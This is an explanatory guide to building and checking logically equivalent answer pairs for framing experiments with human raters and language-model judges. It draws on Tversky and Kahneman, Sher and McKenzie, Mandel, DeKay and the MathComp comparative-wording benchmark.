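# Building and checking logically equivalent answer pairs for tests of framing

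## What an equivalent answer pair is and what it is for

An equivalent answer pair is two answers to the same question that state the same facts in different words. Researchers use these pairs to test whether wording alone changes how raters score an answer. The raters may be people or language models acting as judges. Suppose a patient asks how well a treatment works. One answer is "90% of patients survive at least five years", and the other is "10% die within five years". The researchers randomly assign each rater to one of the answers, ask them all the same rating question and compare the average ratings. Because the facts are the same and the two groups of raters differ only by chance, the researchers attribute any gap larger than chance would produce to the wording.

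A fact's frame is the wording chosen for it from several true ones. The survival answer has a positive frame, because it names the favourable side of the outcome, and the death answer has a negative frame. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) also counts structures of knowledge in the mind as frames, such as what someone expects of a child's birthday party. In a rating test, the frame is a property of the text, because the tester changes only the text.

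Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested a pair close to the opening one in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. They asked 364 people to read about a new treatment for a rare disease and rate its effectiveness on a slider from 0 to 10. Some read that 85% of patients survive at least five years, and the others read that 15% die within five years. Ratings were about 2.4 points higher with the survival wording.

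That gap measures the effect of the frame only if the two texts match in content. Suppose the survival answer also mentioned that most patients return to work. Raters might then be right to score it higher, because they would have learned something good about the treatment that the other group had not. A faulty pair can also hide an effect. If the death answer added that the old treatment killed twice as many, that good news might offset the negative wording and leave the average scores equal. Adding more raters would not fix either problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

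### Two standards of equivalence

The usual standard is logical equivalence, which means that each answer is true in exactly the situations where the other is. To meet this standard, each answer must entail the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), apply it to a pair much like the opening one, noting that 20% of patients die within five years if and only if 80% survive.

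Whether the two answers entail each other depends on background assumptions, which a careful builder writes down. If 180 of 200 patients are alive after five years and 20 are dead, then 90% are alive, 10% are dead, and either percentage can be calculated from the other. If the researchers had lost touch with 8 of the 20 who died, they could still report that 90% are known to be alive, but only 12 patients, or 6%, would be known to have died, and neither percentage could be calculated from the other. The equivalence therefore requires that every patient's fate is known, that both percentages refer to the same patients, that "90%" means exactly 90% rather than 90% or more, and that a death on the last day counts in only one of the percentages.

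Every meaningful statement has infinitely many logical equivalents, as Sher and McKenzie point out. For example, the same cup of water is "1/4-full", "3/4-empty" and "twice as full as a 1/8-full cup", but nobody would expect a listener to infer the same things from all three descriptions. Logically equivalent statements also need not be synonymous, as the linguist Bart Geurts argued using a substitution test. If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same outcome, but calling it good news that 200 are saved sounds very different from calling it good news that 400 are lost.

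Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a standard stricter than logical equivalence, which they called information equivalence. Two wordings meet it when a reader can draw no conclusion relevant to the judgement from the speaker's choice between them. The bare facts of 90% survival and 10% mortality support the same inferences. However, a rater learns the fact through someone's choice of wording, and "the doctor said 90% survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor said 10% die".

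In their 2008 chapter Sher and McKenzie give the point a probabilistic form. Let C be some condition that matters to the judgement, here that the new treatment keeps more patients alive than the old one, and let the speaker choose between two wordings. Then:

If P("survive" | C) > P("survive" | not C), then P(C | "survive") > P(C | "die").

Suppose, for example, that doctors use the survival wording 80% of the time when the new treatment is better than the old one and 60% of the time when it is not, and that a patient starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. The patient should then put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.40/0.70, or about 57%, after hearing the survival wording, and at 0.10/0.30, or about 33%, after hearing the death wording. The opening pair can therefore be logically equivalent without being informationally equivalent, and experiments on speakers and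 listeners suggest that this is often true of pairs of this kind.

In an experiment, however, the tester picks the frame at random, so the choice of wording gives no information about the treatment. The raters have no reason to know that, and they read the answer as they would any other, with habits formed in conversations where people choose their words for reasons.

### Description invariance and the disease problem

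Such pairs are of interest because they test description invariance, the principle of rational choice that equivalent descriptions of the same thing should receive the same judgement. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), thought the principle so basic that theorists assumed it when describing the options and did not state it as an axiom to test. By then, Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments had made it testable.

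The best known of these is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. For one group of 152, Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read the same story with outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A. Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical" and concluded that the change from lives saved to lives lost had moved people from avoiding risk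 to seeking it.

The disease problem is a flawed model for building pairs because it describes the risky programmes more fully than the sure ones. The risky programmes include both what happens if the gamble succeeds and what happens if it fails, but readers have to work out for themselves what happens to the other 400 people under Program A. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* lists this omission as a possible cause of the effect and reports that completing the sure option, or trimming the risky one, changes the results radically. According to McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, the effect disappeared in a 1995 experiment by Anton Kühberger once people read that 200 would be saved and 400 would not. So two texts can be equivalent given the cover story and still differ in how much of the outcome they state.

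In response to such disputes, Tversky and Kahneman came to favour a more lenient criterion, under which two descriptions are equivalent if the decision-maker would, on reflection, treat them as equivalent. Asking raters to apply this criterion is a poor substitute for checking the texts, because the verdict would change with the sample. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. When asked afterwards whether the versions should be treated the same, 69% agreed in one experiment and only 47% in another.

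The disease problem is also only one kind of framing task. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted the literature into three:

- **Risky choice framing** sets a sure option against a gamble and words the outcomes of both as gains or as losses. The disease problem belongs here.
- **Attribute framing** describes one property of one thing from its good or its bad side, as with beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". The usual result is a valence-consistent shift, meaning that ratings go up with the favourable wording.
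- **Goal framing** presents an action through the benefit of taking it or the cost of not taking it. In one study women read either that breast self-examination increases the chance of finding a treatable tumour or that skipping it decreases the chance.

Most answer pairs for rating tests, including the opening pair, are attribute frames. These are the easiest to check because they involve one object, one property and usually one number. Goal frames need more care because the comparison is often unstated in the texts. "Doing it raises the chance" and "not doing it lowers the chance" are equivalent only if both compare the same two courses of action.

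### Different words or different facts

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes equivalency framing from emphasis framing. Equivalency framing uses logically equivalent phrases, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing, which includes much of what journalists and political scientists call framing, draws attention to different considerations. A report on a Ku Klux Klan rally may present it as a question of free speech or of public safety, and government spending on the poor may appear as a way to help people get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. Both statements in an emphasis pair can be true, but they are not equivalent, since each selects a different subset of the facts.

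A rating test cannot isolate the effect of wording if it uses emphasis pairs, in which the two answers state different facts. For example, "90% of patients survive at least five years" and "The treatment requires three weeks in hospital" might both be accurate answers to a patient's question. One will probably get the better rating, but the gap could reflect a sound view of which fact matters more. Emphasis pairs are still useful for studying what people care about.

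Some cases are borderline. In surveys from the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman would count results like this as equivalency framing if someone has shown that the wordings are equivalent and not two different questions. That requirement is right, because wordings that look equivalent may not be.

### Reframed answers and reframed questions

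Most tests of framing in language models change the question and let the model write or choose the answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) keeps the scenario and decision constant but states the probability in terms of either a gain or a loss. *DeFrame* (2026) shows that the framing of a question can change how much social bias a model appears to have. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) varies the comparative wording of simple arithmetic prompts whose correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal".

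The effects can be very large. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a prompt in a way the paper treats as logically equivalent raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%, over 3,280 responses. This result doesn't show how the same models would rate two finished answers to a single prompt, so a tester who wants to know that has to measure it.

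The two designs also differ in which texts must be equivalent. When the question changes, the two questions must match, though some benchmarks do not aim for that. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed but names the correct answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in the other, so the model may reason from a false presupposition. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can resist a misleading question, but it would be a bad way to produce an answer pair, because a model given two different questions may include different facts in its replies. It is safer to hold the question fixed and write both answers from a single list of facts.

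### The fact record

That list is the fact record. It is written before anyone chooses a frame, and it gives the population, outcome, number, time window and source that both answers must contain. Here is one for an invented trial behind the opening pair.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 200 adults who began the treatment, with complete follow-up |
| Outcome | Alive or dead, from any cause |
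| Number | 180 alive (90%), 20 dead (10%) |
| Time window | Five years from the start of treatment |
| Source | The trial report |

The positive answer written from the record is "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years, according to the trial report". The negative answer is "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 10% died within five years, according to the trial report". The wording of the two answers now differs only in the frame.

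Comparing an answer with the record reveals small slips. "10% died of the disease within five years" changes the outcome field, because the record covers deaths from any cause. "10% of patients die within five years" changes the population, because it makes a claim about patients in general, while the trial has results for 200 people. Both short answers at the start of this section make that general claim, so they match each other, but neither would match a long answer.

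Tversky and Kahneman described a similar idea in 1986, which they called a canonical representation. They reasoned that framing effects would vanish if people converted every description of a problem into one standard form before judging it. Their example was a choice between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. In the mortality version, the corresponding figures are 10, 32 and 66 deaths. Each pair of numbers adds up to 100, as do the pairs for radiation, yet the share of people who preferred radiation rose from 18% with the survival figures to 44% with the mortality figures. Readers evidently do not do the conversion themselves, so the builder of a pair has to do it in advance, with a separate entry for each treatment and each point in time.

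## Writing numeric complements

A numeric complement is the share left over when a whole divides into two parts that cover everyone and do not overlap. If 90% of a group survived, the complement is the 10% who died. Complements are the easiest answer pairs to write because subtraction supplies the second number. Most mistakes in them lie in the words around the numbers. The procedure has five steps:

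1. Choose an outcome that divides the population into two parts, with every person in exactly one of them.
2. Fix the population, the denominator and the time window.
3. Compute the complement from the counts in the fact record. In the invented trial of 200 adults, 200 − 180 = 20 deaths, and 20/200 = 10%.
4. Write both sentences from one template, changing only the number and the words for the outcome.
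5. Give both numbers to the same precision and keep the sentences about equally long.

The survival pair that Leong and colleagues tested is a good model, and McKenzie and colleagues reprint both versions in full. Both versions open with the same four sentences about the disease and its treatments. The fifth sentence gives the result, and its two wordings differ in length by one word. Only the number, the verb and the phrase before "5 years" change. That phrase has to be "at least" in one version and "within" in the other so that the two time windows meet at the five-year mark.

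### Outcomes with more than two parts

Many real outcomes come in three or more grades. If a treatment cured 120 of 200 patients, improved 50 and left 30 unchanged, the complement of "60% were cured" is "40% were not cured". An easy mistake is to write "15% were unchanged", which leaves out the 50 patients who improved. No single word covers the 40%, since most of them improved without being cured. A reader who takes "not cured" to mean "not helped" will think the treatment worse than it was.

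One fix is to merge two of the grades in the fact record before writing the answers, which gives "85% got better" and "15% did not get better". Another is to give all three shares in both answers and vary the wording of some other fact.

Patients who die of other causes are a less obvious third group, so "10% die of the disease" does not complement "90% survive". Both can be true of the same patients only if nobody dies of anything else. If 14 of the trial's 20 deaths came from the disease and 6 from other causes, then 7% of patients died of the disease and 93% did not, but only 90% survived.

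Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, raised the same doubt about the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at risk. They asked whether the story gives readers any reason to treat "saved" and "lost" as exhaustive and exclusive. A reader might assume that the other 400 people die at some indefinite later time, and so not see their deaths as part of the outcome of a programme that saves 200.

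To test this, they gave 320 students eight problems, four about lives and four about property. Half the students learned only the total at risk. The other half also learned why saving some meant losing the rest. In their version of the disease problem, there was enough medicine for 200 of the 600 patients, and sharing it among all 600 gave a one-third chance that the smaller doses would save everyone. Without the explanation, students chose the sure option 64% of the time in the positive frame and 36% in the negative frame. With the explanation, the figures were 48% and 46%.

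The explanation may have worked by making the two-part split clear or by bringing the unmentioned people to mind. Either way, outcomes such as alive or dead at five years are a good choice, because the meaning of the words already divides people into two groups.

### Denominators and time windows

Shortening the descriptions of two different groups to "patients" can hide a change of denominator. Suppose 190 of the trial's 200 adults finished treatment, and 12 of those 190 died. Then "90% of the patients who began survived" and "6% of the patients who finished died" can both be accurate, but a reader cannot work out one from the other.

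Yearly rates can also break equivalence. "2% of patients die each year" does not match 90% survival over five years, even though 5 × 2 = 10. Each year's deaths come out of a smaller group of survivors, so 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, would be alive after five years. A rate of about 2.1% a year would give the right total, but the answer would still add the claim that the risk is the same every year, which is not in the fact record.

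### Rounding and number formats

If 179 of the 200 adults had survived, the shares would be 89.5% and 10.5%. Rounding halves up gives 90% and 11%, which add up to 101%, and a reader of the second answer would infer that 89% survived. When rounding to whole percentages, this happens only if both shares end in exactly .5. The simplest fix is to round one share and subtract it from 100 to get the other. A builder can also keep the decimal in both answers or give the counts, 179 and 21 out of 200.

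Words of approximation have to match as well. "About 10% died" is true in more situations than "89.5% survived", so "about" belongs in both answers or in neither. Limits change direction, so "more than 90% survived" goes with "fewer than 10% died", and "at least" goes with "at most".

"1 in 10 died" is equivalent to "90% survived", but this pair changes the number format as well as the frame, so a tester who finds a gap can't tell which change caused it. The pair "1 in 10 died" and "9 in 10 survived" changes only the frame. McKenzie and colleagues note that framing effects on risk preferences change when outcomes are given as percentages of lives instead of numbers of lives, so format can matter. The "in 10" format also works only for multiples of 10%. For example, "1 in 10" rounds 10.5% down to 10%, while "21 in 200" is exact.

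Unless the split is even, one answer will have a larger number than the other, whatever the format. Holford, Juanchich and Sirota, in *Characteristics of quantifiers moderate the framing effect*, studied whether the size of a quantity alters the framing effect for pairs such as "75% lean" and "25% fat". If the favourable answer always has the larger number, a rater who is drawn to large numbers will look like one influenced by the frame. A set of pairs should therefore include some in which the good outcome is the rarer one, such as "20% recovered" and "80% did not recover".

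### Relative changes

When a treatment raises survival from 90% to 95%, deaths fall from 10% to 5%. Survival has risen by 5.6%, since 5/90 = 0.056, and deaths have fallen by half. Both figures are correct, and the second sounds far more impressive. They are not equivalent, because neither fixes the levels:

| Statement | Also true if |
|---|---|
| Survival rose by 5.6% | Survival went from 54% to 57%, and deaths fell by only 6.5% |
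| Deaths fell by half | Deaths went from 2% to 1%, and survival rose by only 1% |

Together the two figures determine the starting level. If survival rises by a fraction a and deaths fall by a fraction b, the old survival rate is b/(a + b), which is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0556), or 90%. But each rater sees only one answer, so they cannot combine the two figures. The equivalent pair is "survival rose from 90% to 95%" and "deaths fell from 10% to 5%". If there is no room for four numbers, a change in percentage points is safer than a relative change, because a five-point rise in survival always means a five-point fall in deaths.

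### Reading "90%" as "at least 90%"

A pair can pass all these checks and still mean different things to its readers, because people often use a number as a minimum. If a café gives a free coffee to anyone with 50 points, a customer with 70 points gets one too. Someone who reads "90% survive" as "at least 90% survive" allows for any survival rate from 90% to 100%, while reading "10% die" as "at least 10% die" allows for any survival rate from 0% to 90%. These ranges overlap only at 90%, and otherwise the first answer describes a better treatment. A rater who reads the answers this way and scores the first one higher is responding sensibly to a difference in meaning.

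Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objected to the usual argument for equivalence in the disease problem, which he called "proof by arithmetic". The argument is that if exactly 600 people are at risk and exactly 200 are saved, then exactly 400 die. The subtraction is correct, but the programme descriptions that people read don't include the word "exactly".

*Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) explains that linguists disagree about what a bare number means. Horn and Levinson hold that "200" conventionally means "at least 200", and that readers infer "exactly 200" because a speaker who knew of more would have given the higher number. Geurts thinks that number words have both senses, with the exact one more basic. Carston argues that the word itself doesn't specify which sense is meant, and that context determines it.

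All three views allow the minimum reading in some contexts. That reading is easiest to justify when the speaker may not know the full figure. The disease story is unclear on this point, since readers must assume "exact scientific estimates".

Mandel tested the idea in three experiments published in 2014. In the first, each participant answered both versions of the disease problem, with other tasks in between. The framing effect was large when the sure options contained "at least" and not significant when they contained "exactly". The second experiment used a story about 600 people stranded in a war zone and showed each participant one frame. With bare numbers, 58% chose the sure option when told it would save 200 people, and 26% did when told 400 would die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

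In the third experiment, Mandel asked participants how they had read the number. With the usual wording, 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only the "at least" readers showed a framing effect. Mandel calculated that 76% of participants chose the better option given their own reading of the numbers.

The same idea suggests another explanation for what Jou and colleagues found. When Mandel told people that there were only 200 doses of vaccine, 71% read "200 saved" as "at most 200", and 64% read "400 die" as "at least 400". On both readings no more than 200 people survive, so neither frame describes a better programme.

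### How much the minimum reading explains

Mandel's second experiment had only about 38 people in each condition, and the drop in the framing effect with "exactly" was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated it for the blog Data Colada with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". A colleague of theirs had used "exactly" in class for years. Among 250 students in two recent years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel replied that his results and the replication's did not differ significantly, and that the replication's participants seemed to barely notice the difference between "exactly" and "at least".

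Another problem is that people who are asked how they read a number just after making a choice may answer in a way that justifies the choice. *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) describes an experiment by Claus that put other tasks between the choice and the question. This time 79% reported an exact reading, and those people showed a framing effect too.

The minimum reading is also implausible for monetary gambles. Someone who can have $200 for certain or toss a coin for $400 has no reason to think the $200 might turn out to be more. Yet framing effects also occur with money, as DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, using a problem with $15,000 of investments at stake.

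The money experiment by Teigen and Nikolaisen that Mandel cites is weak evidence for his view. Participants compared two forecasts, one that 250,000 of 600,000 Norwegian kroner would be saved and one that 150,000 would be, when the true figure was 200,000. By Mandel's account, they judged the forecaster who guessed too high to be more accurate. A minimum reading predicts the reverse, since "at least 150,000" was true and "at least 250,000" was false. In any case, a forecast can be wrong, unlike the stated payoff of a bet.

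Some people probably read numbers as minimums in some contexts, but this is unlikely to fully explain framing effects. A test builder can write answers that discourage this reading without settling how much it matters. For example, "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years" reports a completed count and gives the total. This leaves less room for "or more" than the forecast "90% of patients will survive".

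### Adding "exactly"

The simplest remedy is to put "exactly" before both numbers, which adds one word to each answer and leaves the frames unchanged. Claus and Walch tried this on an attribute frame, which is closer to a typical answer pair than the disease problem. They asked 52 German-speaking students whether to fund a project team after reading either that exactly 30 of its last 50 projects had been successful or that exactly 20 had been unsuccessful. Approval was 92.3% with the positive frame and 65.4% with the negative frame. Because both numbers were exact, a minimum reading is unlikely to explain the gap.

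"Exactly" makes a rounded number false, because "exactly 90%" is wrong when the true figure is 89.5%. It can also sound odd in ordinary prose, and raters may wonder why it is there. If the fact record has counts, "180 of the 200 adults survived" serves much the same purpose and sounds more natural.

Other modifiers are riskier because people respond to their wording as well as to the limit they set. In a second experiment, Claus and Walch gave 101 students the war-zone problem with either "up to" or "at most" before the numbers, two phrases that set the same upper limit. The students who read "up to" showed the usual framing effect, and those who read "at most" showed the reverse. Claus had earlier found no framing effect with "more than 200 people will survive" and "fewer than 400 people will die", which are equivalent when 600 are at risk. A tester using that pair could wrongly conclude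 that survival and death wordings make no difference.

### Stating both parts

The other remedy is to state the part that the sure options leave out, an omission Kühberger objects to in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. When Mandel wrote out both parts ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share of "at least" readings fell from 64% to 24%, "exactly" readings rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared, as it had in Kühberger's 1995 experiment. When Kühberger gave only the negated part, "400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame and "200 people will not die" in the loss frame, the framing effect reversed.

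Larger studies have since found that some of the effect remains. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), DeKay and Dou compared 18 ways of describing the options and still found a framing effect when both frames gave the same parts of the outcome. Their test of fully described options had only 97 participants, so DeKay ran the study again with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble when the gamble itself was fully described. The wordings are for a problem with 600 lives at risk.

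| Part given in the sure option | Gain wording | Chose gamble | Loss wording | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part | 200 are saved | 23.8% | 200 do not die | 25.5% |
| Both parts | 200 are saved and 400 are not saved | 25.0% | 200 do not die and 400 die | 34.9% |
| Bad part | 400 are not saved | 35.2% | 400 die | 47.5% |

The classic disease problem compares "200 are saved" with "400 die", a gap of 23.7 percentage points. Stating both parts reduces the gap to 9.9 points, so much of the classic effect depends on which part the text omits. Comparing "400 are not saved" with "200 do not die" reproduces Kühberger's reversal. Reading the numbers as minimums cannot explain the remaining 9.9 points, because the full descriptions cover everyone. It also cannot explain why more people gambled after "400 die" than after "400 are not saved", since "at least 400" would be equally bad in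 both.

If both answers in a pair read "90% survived and 10% died", they are identical and there is no framing difference to test. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* replaced the gain and loss versions with one standard sentence giving both probabilities. The rate at which models changed their recommendation between frames fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when they were asked the same thing twice.

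A builder can give both numbers and still keep each answer in a single frame by pairing "90% survived and 10% did not survive" with "10% died and 90% did not die", but these sentences are clumsy and each contains a negation. One-sided answers with an exact count are better as the main pair. Running the two-sided pair as well shows how much of the gap between frames depends on leaving out the other number.

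### "Fail" and "do not succeed"

"10% fail" and "10% do not succeed" are both complements of "90% succeed", provided that every attempt ends in one or the other. They differ from it in different ways. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, points out that problems like the disease problem mix two factors, whether the key word is positive or negative and whether the sentence affirms or negates it. Crossing the two gives four equivalent sentences:

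| Key word | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% succeed | 10% do not succeed |
| Negative | 10% fail | 90% do not fail |

Changing "90% succeed" to "10% fail" replaces a good word with a bad one, whereas "10% do not succeed" keeps the good word and makes the meaning unfavourable with "not". Fisher suggests that this mixture may weaken the framing effect. DeKay's results are consistent with this, as 47.5% of choices went to the gamble after "400 die" and 35.2% after "400 are not saved". DeKay estimated that if "400 die" counts as −1 for readers, "400 are not saved" counts as only about −0.23. However, he had not preregistered the model behind this estimate, and the model also predicts a clear gap between "200 are saved" and "200 do not die", where the table shows almost none.

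One advantage of negation is that "do not succeed" covers everyone outside the "succeed" group, whereas "fail" may leave out attempts still under way. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used negation for all its loss frames, which kept the probabilities complementary but may have made the frames milder than "fail" would have. If the fact record shows that every attempt has ended in success or failure, "fail" is the better choice, because it is shorter and changes the frame without adding a negation. If some attempts are unfinished, the builder needs "do not succeed" or "have not succeeded so far", and should not pool the results with those from pairs that use a negative word such as "fail".

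## Rewording attributes and comparisons

Many facts in an answer are stated without a percentage, such as whether a part is present or absent, whether a hotel is cheap or expensive, or which of two products costs more. A builder can reframe such a fact by replacing a word with its opposite and adjusting the rest of the sentence. Whether the new sentence is equivalent to the original depends on the kind of opposite.

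### Contradictories and contraries

Two words are contradictories if exactly one of them applies in every case. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, gives the example of a basketball player's shots. The player either made or missed each one, so "he did not make the shot" means the same as "he missed the shot". Two words are contraries if they cannot both apply but may both fail to. A mid-priced hotel is neither cheap nor expensive. A path with a few loose stones may be neither safe nor dangerous, so "not safe" does not mean "dangerous".

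*Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, a paper on negated adjectives, uses two thresholds to explain why "not tall" does not mean "short". Suppose a man counts as tall above 185 cm and as short below 175 cm. A man of 180 cm is then neither. "Not tall" is true of him and of every short man, so "short" implies "not tall", but not the reverse. A builder who checks only whether "short" implies "not tall" will wrongly approve the pair as equivalent. The prefix "un-" can mislead in the same way. An unhappy customer is not happy, but a customer who is not happy may be indifferent.

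One can test whether two opposites are contradictories by replacing one with "not" plus the other and looking for a case where only one of the two sentences is true. "He missed the shot" can be replaced with "he did not make the shot" because every shot is either made or missed. "The hotel is expensive" can't be replaced with "the hotel is not cheap" because a mid-priced hotel is neither expensive nor cheap.

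Two opposites are contraries if "It is neither X nor Y" can be true. "Cheap" and "expensive" are contraries because a hotel can be neither, whereas a shot must be either made or missed.

The cases have to come from the population in the fact record. A shot the player never took is neither made nor missed, but it is not one of his shots. A saved penalty kick is a real case, and it is neither "scored" nor "missed" if "missed" means off target.

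Some adjectives describe a scale with an end point, and these are often safer to swap. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* classifies adjectives by whether their scale is open or closed and whether the standard for using them is absolute or depends on context. A linguistics handout from Stanford puts "tall" and "expensive" on open scales and treats "dry", "pure" and "straight" as absolute. If any moisture makes a surface wet, every surface is either wet or dry. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner's *Negation, polarity and scale structure* similarly concludes from experiments that "not clean" entails "dirty". But people also use these words loosely and may call a slightly damp towel dry, so the fact record should state the standard for each word.

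"Full" and "empty" are contraries, because a half-full glass is neither. Fisher explains that descriptions using the two words are equivalent when their amounts add up to a whole, so "three-quarters full" matches "a quarter empty". This works because the scale has two ends, unlike the scale for "expensive", which has no upper limit and so can't be divided into quarters.

| Word pair | Can "not X" replace Y? | Reason |
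|---|---|---|
| Made, missed (shots taken) | Yes | Every shot is one or the other |
| Present, absent | Yes, for a stated place and time | Nothing is partly in attendance |
| Passed, failed | Yes, if every result is in | A deferred result would be a third case |
| Wet, dry | Only with a stated limit | People disagree about "damp" |
| Full, empty | Only with complementary amounts | Most glasses are in between |
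| Safe, dangerous | No | Moderate risks are in between |
| Cheap, expensive | No | Mid-range prices are in between, and the standard varies by product |
| Happy, unhappy | No | Indifferent people are in between |

When a fact record contains only a contrary such as "safe", the builder should check the source for the facts the word summarises. "No injuries in 1,000 climbs" can be reworded as "1,000 climbs without injury", but "safe" cannot be reworded equivalently using "dangerous". If the source offers nothing more specific, it is best to keep the same word in both answers and reframe another fact.

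### Converse comparisons

"Costs more than" and "costs less than" are converses, which means that A costs more than B exactly when B costs less than A. Contraries such as "cheap" and "expensive" also have converse comparatives. An item can be neither cheap nor expensive, but "A is more expensive than B" is still true exactly when "B is cheaper than A" is, because both sentences compare the same two prices.

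A quick check for equivalence is to compare the two statements when A's price is higher, when B's is higher, and when the prices are equal. "A costs more than B" and its converse, "B costs less than A", agree in all three cases. "B does not cost more than A" fails the check because it is also true when the prices are equal, so it is weaker than "A costs more than B".

Comparisons of amounts also need care when reworded. "A costs $20 more than B" is equivalent to "B costs $20 less than A", and "A costs twice as much as B" is equivalent to "B costs half as much as A". But if A costs 25% more than B, then B costs 20% less than A, because the percentage is now based on A's higher price.

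Replacing a comparison with its converse can still change ratings. Flusberg and colleagues describe work by Inbar and Evers (2022) that compared "A is better than B" with "B is worse than A". Participants rated both items lower after reading "worse" and saw a larger gap between them. Inbar and Evers attribute this to markedness. "Better" is the unmarked word and gives little indication of where the items stand on the scale, whereas the marked word "worse" suggests the low end. "B is worse than A" may therefore make both items sound poor, even though it can be true of two excellent products.

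The swap also changes which item comes first. A rater asked about A may care whether an answer opens with A or B. A tester can separate the effect of order from that of the comparative by adding "Compared with B, A is better" and "Compared with A, B is worse", so that each comparative appears once with A first and once with B first.

### MathComp

When the facts are quantities, a comparison has a correct answer, so a tester can count errors instead of comparing opinions. *More or Less Wrong* does this with MathComp, a benchmark of 300 scenarios that each describe two people doing the same thing, such as cleaning. In one, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, while Person B swaps the Wednesday and Saturday hours. Both total 28 hours, so the answer is "equal". The researchers generated the scenarios with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Two reviewers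 checked the equations, and a script computed the totals. The correct answer, which always compares Person B with Person A, is "less" in 119 scenarios, "equal" in 94 and "more" in 87.

Each scenario comes with 14 prompts. Seven wordings appear either before or after the main question. One is neutral, three ask a direct question using "more", "less" or "equal", and three make an indirect suggestion with one of those words, such as "Person A often spends more". The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. They measured errors towards each answer y as follows:

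DirErr(y) = (cases where the model wrongly answers y) / (cases where y is not the correct answer)

A DirErr of 100% for "more" means the model answered "more" every time it was wrong to do so. With neutral prompts at the beginning, this rate already ranged from 26% for Sonnet to 93% for the 3B version of Qwen. Part of the table below shows the results when the indirect suggestion came at the end.

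| Model | Prompt | Wrongly answers "more" | Wrongly answers "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Neutral | 69.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Suggests "more" | 95.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Suggests "less" | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Neutral | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Suggests "more" | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Suggests "less" | 58.2% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o-mini followed the word in the prompt almost completely, which fits the paper's main conclusion that comparative words bias answers towards the same words. Sonnet mostly moved the other way, likely because the suggestion is about Person A and the answer is about Person B. If Person A often spends more, then Person B probably spends less, so a model that works out the converse will tend to answer "less".

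The indirect suggestion also changes more than the wording, because "Person A often spends more" makes a claim about someone's habits that the neutral prompt does not. The models should have ignored this claim, since the totals determine the answer, but a builder could not use the two prompts as an equivalent pair. The direct questions are a cleaner test, although "Did Person A spend more?" and "Did Person A spend less?" have different correct answers if read as yes-or-no questions.

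Asking the models to reason step by step in free text brought most error rates below 30%. Errors persisted more when the reasoning had to fit a structured format. The researchers checked those responses by hand and found that models often solved the problem and then gave the converse of the expected answer. If Person B had spent more and the prompt stressed "less", a model might reply that Person A spent less than Person B. That is true, but the scoring counted it as an error because the expected label was "more". A test of comparisons should therefore record who is compared with whom, as well as the comparative word.

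The responses date from May 2025, and the larger models generally made fewer of these errors, so the exact rates are a poor guide to newer models. However, any model or human rater can be confused about converses.

### Symmetrical statements and the passive voice

A symmetric relation is its own converse, so the builder can swap the two names without changing any other words. "A and B cost the same" means the same as "B and A cost the same". Swapping the names in "X is as good as Y" is less reliable, because the phrase can mean "at least as good", as in "X is as good as Y, if not better". The swap is safe only with "exactly as good as" or "equally good".

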